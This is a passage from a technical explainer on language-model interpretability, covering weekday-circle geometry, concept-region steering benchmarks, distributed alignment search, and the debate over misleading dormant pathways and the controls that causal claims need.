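As the wording favoured the two days more equally, the activations moved towards the centre along one day's spoke instead of around the ring. For pairs two days apart, the average radius fell from 0.56 to 0.43 times that of the fitted ring. The average distance from the nearest spoke hardly changed (0.19 days for the firm statements and 0.22 for the evenly split ones). When the wording favoured the other day, 76–95% of the activations aligned with that day's spoke.

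Individual activations stayed near Monday or Wednesday, but their average over many prompts could still point toward Tuesday. An average that falls between two known examples is weak evidence of an in-between state unless individual activations also fall there.

"Usually" and "sometimes" describe how often something happens, which isn't quite the same as doubt, but five other sets of wordings, including stated odds and percentages, gave the same pattern. The clusters for neighbouring days don't separate cleanly because their spokes are too close together, so the evidence is strongest for days two or three apart.

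Wurgaft and colleagues had also found, in the larger Llama 3.1 70B, that uncertainty changed something other than position around the ring of weekdays. When a question added more days, the model was less certain, and the weekday centroids formed another ring alongside the first. Together, the rings looked like a curved cylinder.

### Ordinary text moves the whole ring

Clock times and split schedules might be the wrong candidates. To search more widely, Gupta and colleagues took 49,678 web page excerpts, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday. They used a third of these to find the weekday plane and projected the rest onto it.

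The gaps between days looked full until Gupta and colleagues controlled for the preceding text. Activations for the same day had a typical scatter of 0.65 ring radii, and neighbouring days are only 0.90 radii apart. The researchers replaced the last word of every excerpt with each of the other six days, which gave seven versions with identical preceding text, and subtracted the average of the seven from each version. The scatter fell to 0.23 radii and the points formed seven separate clusters.

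The text before the day name had mostly shifted all seven days together, without rotating the ring, so a single decoded vector can be misleading. If a press report about an oil company moves every weekday a third of the way across the plane, "Tuesday" may decode to a point near Wednesday even though the day hasn't changed. Swapping the other six days into the same text shows whether Tuesday moved relative to them. If it didn't, its in-between position reflects the context.

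### Why steering looks smoother in late layers

The two groups steered at different depths. At layer 28, only a few layers remain before the output, so changing the activation changes the scores for the seven days fairly directly, and a small step along the curve changes the probabilities slightly. At layer 2, dozens of later computations can still move an unusual activation back towards one of the seven days.

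A toy calculation shows how small repeated corrections can turn a gradual change into a step. Suppose Tuesday is at position 0 and Wednesday is at 1, and each layer replaces a position x with x²(3 − 2x), which moves it slightly towards the nearer day.

| Starting position | After one layer | After four layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.005 |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
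| 0.7 | 0.78 | 0.995 |

With one layer left, the response is nearly proportional to the starting position, while with four left, most positions end up at one of the two days. Real layers are far more complicated, but the measured plateaus sharpened with depth in the same way.

Gupta and colleagues also repeated the experiment with the addition questions that Wurgaft and colleagues had used. The response changed in steps when they steered at the weekday's token at layer 2, and smoothly when they steered at the last token at layer 28. The two tests differed in token position as well as layer. The weekday's token holds the day in the question, while the last token at layer 28 holds the answer the model is about to give. Both observations can therefore be correct, because a point between two days corresponds to a divided answer late in the network, but early on it is an unusual input that later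 layers mostly treat as one day or the other.

The circle is real despite this evidence. The days are in calendar order around it, as we would expect if their word statistics follow the pattern that Karkada and colleagues found for months. Weekdays also make it easy to doubt that points between the examples mean anything, since there are only seven days. Gupta and colleagues leave colours and other continuous concepts for later work.

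### Sampling a whole concept

A concept like animals has no obvious curve to follow, so the question is whether a whole region of activation space belongs to the concept. *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) tests this by drawing random points from the region and steering with them. If the region is right, the resulting texts should mention only animals (exclusivity) and cover all kinds of animal (completeness). *Localizing and Evaluating Multinomial Concepts with Affine Subspaces* calls these aims precision and recall.

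The benchmark covers six concepts: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. The four models are Gemma-3-1B, Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3.5-4B. To collect activations, Appapogu and colleagues used sentences that stop just before the concept word, such as "The country that contains the Great Pyramid of Giza is". They compared ten methods of finding the region:

| What the method finds | Methods |
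|---|---|
| One direction from the origin | Difference in means; ReFT-r1, which learns a direction for steering |
| An affine subspace | PCA; factor analysis; linear probe; low-rank probe; differences between all pairs of class means |
| Several separate directions | Sparse autoencoder |
| One local region | Mixture of factor analysers |
| A curve | Spline |

An affine subspace is a flat space that need not pass through the origin. Its points have the form

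p = b + Lq

where the columns of L are the directions of the subspace, q gives the position along them, and the offset b is a fixed starting point. Here b is the average activation for the concept. Animal activations might share a large component that marks them as animals, and differ from one another along a few further directions. A subspace through the origin can include those differences and still miss the shared component.

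To sample from the subspace, one draws the entries of q from a normal distribution, with a spread that keeps most points as long as real activations. The steered activation is a mixture of the original h and the sample p:

h′ = (1 − α)h + αp

The strength α decreases as the model generates text, which helps keep the text fluent. Each test generated 30 texts for each of five unrelated instructions, 150 in total. Another language model scored the texts from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, fluency and adherence to the instruction. A fourth score, for diversity, measured how evenly the texts covered the concept's members and categories.

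The overall score is the harmonic mean of the four, which punishes a single weakness. A method that scores 2 on three measures and 0.5 on diversity gets 1.14, where an ordinary average would be 1.63. These are the averages over the six concepts:

| Way of steering | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-4B | Gemma-3-1B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.71 | 1.61 | 0.98 | 1.75 |
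| Pairwise mean differences (affine) | 1.22 | 1.26 | 1.59 | 1.45 |
| Mixture of factor analysers | 0.84 | 1.30 | 1.40 | 0.92 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.12 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 1.25 |
| Difference in means (one direction) | 1.10 | 0.74 | 1.04 | 1.14 |
| Random points around the average | 0.32 | 0.31 | 1.39 | 0.63 |

The other four affine methods scored within 0.1 of the one shown. Affine subspaces clearly beat single directions, but the single-direction methods also lacked an offset, so this isn't good evidence that the concepts need many dimensions. Scores fell in all four models when Appapogu and colleagues removed the offset from the affine methods. With the offset in place, changing the number of dimensions between 1 and 16 made little difference.

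The last row of the table tests the offset without any chosen directions. In Gemma-3-1B, random points around the concept's average did nearly as well as the affine methods. In the other three models they did very badly, so the directions matter there as well as the offset. Noise in every direction may damage an activation in ways unrelated to the concept, which makes this a harsh test of the offset.

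In the three larger models, asking the model to talk about the concept had a higher average score than any of the nine methods tested on all six concepts. In Gemma-3-1B, which often failed to include the concept when asked, this approach scored lower than eight of the nine. So finding the region has little practical advantage for steering so far. Its value would be as evidence about the model, but the benchmark has a gap in that area.

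The gap is easiest to see with weekdays, the concept on which Appapogu and colleagues tested the spline. They sampled points evenly along the curve, so almost every sample fell between two days. The spline scored 1.93 in Gemma-3-27B, above prompting at 1.87, but in Llama it scored 1.71 and all five affine methods did better. These results show that points between the days can make a model write fluently about days, but the scoring doesn't check which day appears. If a sample between Tuesday and Wednesday produces a text about Sunday, it still gets the top score as long as the texts together cover the week.

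Animals that were missing from the fitting data raise a similar problem. In Gemma-3-1B, steering with points from factor analysis produced an average of 72 mentions of such animals. The points between "lion" and "horse" may encode other real animals, or a general push towards animals may lead the model to produce a familiar one. The second explanation is plausible because steering with the single difference-in-means direction produced 41 mentions.

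Another reason for caution is that, in Gemma-3-27B, some real concepts scored below a control group of unrelated nouns, such as "door" and "bread", which should not share a low-dimensional region. Appapogu and colleagues suggest that either the tested shapes don't suit those concepts or the methods failed to find them.

### What to call an in-between value

For a discrete concept such as the day of the week, a point between two known examples is only a position in the target space until a test shows what it means. A point between Tuesday and Wednesday can fairly be described in those words, but not as "late on Tuesday", a reading that the evidence from Llama counts against. In a late layer, the point can be called a divided answer if the model's probabilities at that step are split between the two days.

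Points between the known examples can be meaningful when the concept is continuous. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) gives temperature as an example of a quantity that varies smoothly along a line. If the training examples included only 10°C and 20°C, a decoded 17°C can still be called an estimate of 17°C, provided that new texts about 17°C decode close to it. For ages, one could test the interpolated parts of the curve by fitting it only to multiples of ten and checking where known ages left out of the fit, such as 25, fall.

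Images make it easy to produce inputs that lie between two concepts. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, used sequences of 11 images that changed gradually from yellow through orange to red, from a line to a square, or from a standing man to a lying one. In the plane of the two end concepts, the representations followed a straight line from one to the other, although training on language could have forced them into separate categories. This result supports calling a point between yellow and red an intermediate colour, but a projection onto two chosen directions doesn't show what the model does with that point.

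When nobody knows whether the points between known examples mean anything, the safest report gives the coordinates and the nearest known examples. Settling the question requires inputs whose intermediate values are known independently of the model. If the points between are meaningful, the individual activations for these inputs, not just their average, should fall between the known examples once the shift due to context is subtracted. Setting an early activation to the same intermediate point should also make the model respond as it does to those inputs. Points between weekdays fail both parts of this test as representations of time of day. Activations for clock times stay close to their own day, and moving an activation halfway to the next day barely changes the train departure time the model gives.

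## Does the model use the space that was decoded?

A readout can decode a concept from directions that the rest of the model doesn't use. Later layers may get the concept from other directions or another token position, or may not use it at all. To test whether the model uses the decoded directions, researchers change the activation along them and check whether the output changes as predicted. They have done this with Othello squares and the weekday circle.

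Those experiments started from directions that a readout or an autoencoder had already found. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead finds directions by their effect on the model's answers.

### Distributed alignment search

1. Write down a causal model, meaning a few variables and rules that might explain the answers. For "What month is six months after August?", the variables could be the starting month, the offset (six) and the answer.
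2. Pick one variable, a layer, a token position and a number of dimensions k. Start with a matrix R whose k columns have length 1 and are at right angles to one another.
3. Run the model on two prompts, and replace the first activation's component in the subspace with the second's:

h_new = h_o + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀh_o)

4. Let the model finish the original prompt from h_new. Here h_o comes from the original prompt and h_c from the other one. If the original is "two months after April" and the starting month comes from "six months after October", the causal model predicts "December", two months after October.
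5. Adjust R by gradient descent to make the predicted answers more probable, leaving the model's own weights unchanged.
6. On new pairs of prompts, count how often the model gives the predicted answer. The technical name for this share is interchange intervention accuracy, or "swap accuracy" for short.

Suppose k = 1, R has the single column (0.6, 0.8), h_o = (1, 2) and h_c = (6, 2). Then Rᵀh_o = 2.2 and Rᵀh_c = 5.2, so the swap adds 3 × (0.6, 0.8) to h_o and gives (2.8, 4.4). The second coordinate is 4.4, although it was 2 for both prompts. A swap can therefore create an activation unlike either original, and this later became the main objection to the method.

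*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) describes the same operation in three steps: rotating the activation, replacing k of its coordinates, and rotating it back. Standard DAS requires trying several values of k, while a variant called Boundless DAS learns k during training. Rᵀh is a linear readout with k outputs, but its axes are arbitrary, like those of the structural probe.

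### How Llama adds six months to August

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B works out which month is six months after August by computing 6 + 8 = 14 and then converting 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months in a circle and could get the answer by moving six steps round it.

The model's mistakes already suggested this. With offsets of up to 24 months, it was always right when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% of the time when the sum was larger. If the model were rotating round a circle, going past December should not make it less accurate.

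Feucht and colleagues then trained DAS on 3,584 pairs of prompts and tested it on 512 others, using only prompts that the model answered correctly. They applied it at the last token of the prompt, before and after the feed-forward part of each layer. The table shows the swap accuracy at layer 18.

| Task | Starting value, before | Offset, before | Answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
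| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Plain addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

After the feed-forward part, the swap accuracy for the starting month fell by about 80 points. This suggests that layer 18 combines the month and the offset into something closer to an answer. In plain addition, the two inputs were harder to separate, perhaps because the model had already begun to mix them.

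To find out what that intermediate result was, Feucht and colleagues swapped activations between tasks, using the subspaces for both tasks together. Moving the result of "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February". On the months task, these swaps produced the predicted answer about as often as the model normally answers correctly. They succeeded at least 40% of the time on each of the three cyclic tasks.

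The reverse swap moved the result of "six months after August" into an addition prompt, and the model output 14, or sometimes 114. Across the months questions, it gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, over 60% of the time, and the swap never made a month more probable. Sums of 3 and 15 both correspond to March, but they produced different numbers, so the subspace must contain more than the month. Even when the model had answered a months question wrongly, the swap revealed the correct sum (30 for "twenty months after October") 63% of the time.

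### The 28 neurons

Feucht and colleagues looked for neurons in layer 18 whose output weights lay largely in the DAS subspace for the answer to an addition. They found 28, about 0.2% of the layer's feed-forward neurons. The table shows the model's accuracy for offsets within one cycle after setting either these neurons or all the others in the layer to zero.

| Task | Unchanged | Only the 28 active | The 28 set to zero | Chance |
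|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
| Plain addition | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |

The neurons fall into groups that respond to the sum with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A neuron with period 10 responds the same way to 4, 14 and 24. Two neurons track whether the sum is odd or even. Setting only those two to zero moved probability from the correct month to its neighbours.

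### The circle that a readout would have missed

Feucht and colleagues could decode a circle of months at the month's own token throughout the layers. At the last token, they couldn't reliably decode a circle of answers until layers 22–25, although swaps could already control the answer after layer 18. The circle of months is therefore decodable at the month's token but absent where the model does the sum, and we couldn't learn this from a high R² at the month's token.

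The layer 18 activations at the last token contain circles, but their periods are not 12. For a sum s, the targets cos(2πs/10) and sin(2πs/10) define a circle of ten steps. Readouts fitted to such targets on plain addition also found circles in the activations for months, weekdays and hours. So the months readout failed there because its targets defined a circle of 12 steps, much as the black/white labels failed in Othello.

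On average, changing the activation along these addition circles shifted the model's answers for months to the predicted ones. But Feucht and colleagues had to enlarge the circles' radius tenfold, and the method failed for some prompts, so these directions alone may not control the later layers.

These findings are consistent with the earlier experiments in which moving a weekday around its circle changed the answer, because the circle can supply the day to the calculation even if the calculation happens elsewhere. But they weaken one argument that the weekday circle is a single two-dimensional feature. That argument assumed that the model rotates the point, which would require using both coordinates together. If Llama first converts the day to a number, it doesn't need to rotate the point.

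The results for weekdays are also less tidy. Feucht and colleagues had to count Monday as 5 to make sense of the swaps, and Saturday as 0 to get the most consistent steering, and they don't claim to understand how the model numbers the days. They studied only one model and only forward steps in time, and did not trace how the model turns 14 into February.

### Same shape, different operation

In *Artificial Unintelligence?*, Desai and Pendharkar (2026) tested whether the computations for one task can be used for another with a similar circle. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct nine cyclic tasks with shifts of one or two steps in either direction. Seven tasks, including months, musical notes and chess files, passed their tests for accuracy and circular geometry. For each of these, they searched one layer for a small set of neurons that was enough to preserve the model's preference for the right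 answer.

For a typical pair of tasks, only 12% of the neurons in at least one task's set were in both sets. This differs from the finding of shared neurons in Llama, but the models and search methods also differ, and more than one small set of neurons may be enough for the same task.

Desai and Pendharkar then switched off one task's neurons while the model worked on another task, and filled in their activations from the first task. They measured how much of the lost preference for the right answer came back:

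R = (M_patched − M_off) / (M_full − M_off)

Each M is the score of the right answer minus the score of the highest-scoring wrong answer, and an R of 1 means full recovery. Averaged over 42 ordered pairs of tasks, R was 0.65 higher (95% interval 0.47–0.84) with activations from a prompt with the same shift than with activations from a prompt with a different shift. Both kinds of activation came from a task with a circular representation, so a shared shape alone does not explain the difference.

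It is less clear that the activations carried an operation such as "move forward one step". Desai and Pendharkar matched the prompts by starting position on the circle, so prompts with the same shift also had answers in roughly the same place, and the activations could have supplied that position instead. Prompts that reach the same answer from different starting points and shifts would separate the two explanations. A finer measure of how similar two tasks' operations were had almost no correlation with how well the transfer worked (0.03), and Desai and Pendharkar had too few usable cases in Llama to repeat the analysis.

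### Changing the answer through a dormant pathway

A successful swap can also mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed this with a network that has three hidden units and copies its input x to its output:

hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × (unit 1) + 2 × (unit 2) + 1 × (unit 3) = x

Only unit 3 passes the input on to the output. Unit 1 varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and unit 2 would affect the output but is always zero.

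If we run the network on 1 and replace its component along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 with the component from a run on 5, the hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network behaves as if its input were 5, although unit 3 still holds 1. The swap uses the difference in unit 1 between the two runs to activate unit 2, which is inactive in every normal run.

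Makelov and colleagues looked for this in a real model, GPT-2, using unfinished sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John visit a store, John then hands milk to someone, and the model correctly completes the sentence with "Mary". They used DAS to find a single direction for the order of the two names. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

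| What they swapped | Inside the feed-forward part of layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| The direction found by DAS | 47% | 141% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |

In the feed-forward layer, the disconnected component is the one that the output weights map to zero. In the residual stream, it is the one that three attention heads important for this task can't read.

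Inside the feed-forward part, swapping activations along the DAS direction had a large effect, most of which depended on the direction's disconnected part. Swapping the whole activation there had almost no effect. In the residual stream, removing the disconnected part made little difference. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching in the residual stream, where every component's output arrives, and checking the result in other ways. Feucht and colleagues searched in the residual stream, and their transfers between tasks are an additional check.

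### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Activations spread over many directions, and there is no reason to expect the next weights to be able to read all of their variation. A direction with a disconnected part may reflect how the network represents the concept.

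They also argued that removing the disconnected part would reject unit 3, the obviously correct direction in the toy network. Unit 3's direction is (0, 0, 1), and the part of it that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, swapping along that part changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5.

This calculation doesn't support their point. The swap formula requires a direction of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) has length 0.45. Rescaling it to length 1 gives an output of 5. The toy network can't show whether the test is good, because removing the disconnected part of the misleading direction leaves the same direction, (0, 2, 1), and also gives 5.

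Their criticisms of the experiments are stronger. The direction in the feed-forward part changed GPT-2's actual choice of name only 4% of the time, and they read this as a failure to find anything. A large percentage fall in preference can also reflect a very small change in probability. If a swap lowers the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25%, the preference has halved but the answer is the same. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial shift still matters because several components usually contribute to an answer.

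In a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues pointed out that such a direction could overfit. The experiment with names doesn't have this flaw, because it used different names and sentence templates for training and testing.

Wu and colleagues and Makelov and colleagues agree about the residual stream, where Wu's group found a direction that changed the name 70% of the time. They disagree about what counts as the model's own mechanism. Makelov's group admits that this is hard to define, and that their misleading direction looks like the faithful one in rotated coordinates.

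### When a part does more than the whole

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proposes comparing every learned swap with a swap of the whole activation at the same place. Swapping the whole activation involves no training, so its effect comes from the network alone.

Suppose two prompts' activations differ by (1, 0), and the output rises by 1 for each unit increase in either coordinate. Swapping the whole activation raises the output by 1. Swapping only the component along the direction halfway in angle between (1, 0) and (1, 1) changes the activation by (0.85, 0.35) and raises the output by 1.21. This effect is larger because the swap also changes the second coordinate, which is the same in both prompts.

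Ordinary DAS rewards larger effects, so it tends to find such directions. In a small Qwen model judging film reviews, a DAS direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Training the direction to match the effect of replacing the input removed most of the excess. Tanyel and Ayvaz conclude that a larger effect isn't stronger evidence for a subspace. By this standard, even the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 has a small excess, 141% against 124%.

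### Planting a pathway to see whether DAS takes it

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) showed that common interventions often push activations outside the range that ordinary inputs produce. Some of these shifts are harmless, but others may activate pathways the model doesn't normally use. In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful swaps depend on such a pathway.

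In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models to create cases with a known answer. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt. Disabling them after a successful swap showed whether the swap had depended on them.

When the task was to choose "he" or "she", 81–100% of DAS's successes relied mainly on the planted pathways, for the three types of pathway that drove individual neurons outside their normal range. When the task was to match verbs to subjects, where the models' own signal was stronger, the share was below 8% in GPT-2 but 47–76% in Qwen2.5-7B. On the pronoun task, two common measures of distance from natural activations did worse than chance at identifying the successes that relied mainly on planted pathways. An activation can therefore look normal at the point of the swap and still work through the wrong pathway.

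A better check was to hold the later neurons within the range they had in natural runs with the same output, and measure how much of the preference for the new answer disappeared. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of ordinary successful swaps failed this check. The main exception was in Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of DAS's successes on verbs looked suspicious when Liu and Chen barred it from the most obvious directions.

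These low rates are only partly reassuring, because the check caught under 3% of bad successes when each planted neuron stayed in its normal range but their combination was unusual. It caught 80–94% when individual planted neurons left their normal range.

### Controls for a causal claim

DAS optimises R to produce the predicted answers, so we should expect some success even if the causal model is poor. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) cites a related warning from Sutter and colleagues that any network can match any algorithm if the map is unrestricted. Restricting the map to a linear subspace helps, but a baseline is still needed. The paper counts only how much a learned subspace outperforms random subspaces and what a swap could achieve without the proposed mechanism.

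A random subspace should have the same number of dimensions as the chosen subspace and go through the same procedure at the same layer. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) used such a control and defined its measure in advance as the ratio of the random subspace's effect to the chosen subspace's. The paper notes that it drew only one random subspace, so it can't show how much the effect varies between draws.

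Swapping a learned subspace between two prompts can change an activation more than swapping a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. In an activation of 4,096 numbers, a random 8-dimensional subspace contains on average 8/4,096, or 0.2%, of the squared difference between the prompts. If the learned subspace contains 20%, swapping it moves the activation about ten times as far, and the random swap may fail only because it is small. Scaling the random change to the same length makes the comparison fairer, as does drawing the random directions from those in which activations vary most. Scaling can itself damage the activation, so it is worth reporting results with and without it.

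Researchers should choose predictions that a rival explanation would get wrong, and write them down before running the swaps. In the transfer from months to addition, a subspace holding only the answer month would give the same number for sums of 3 and 15, while one holding the sum would give two different numbers. The weekday numbering is weaker evidence because Feucht and colleagues chose it after seeing the results. They could test it by fixing Monday as 5, predicting the number for each new weekday question, and comparing how often the predictions are correct after the swaps and after random changes of the same size.
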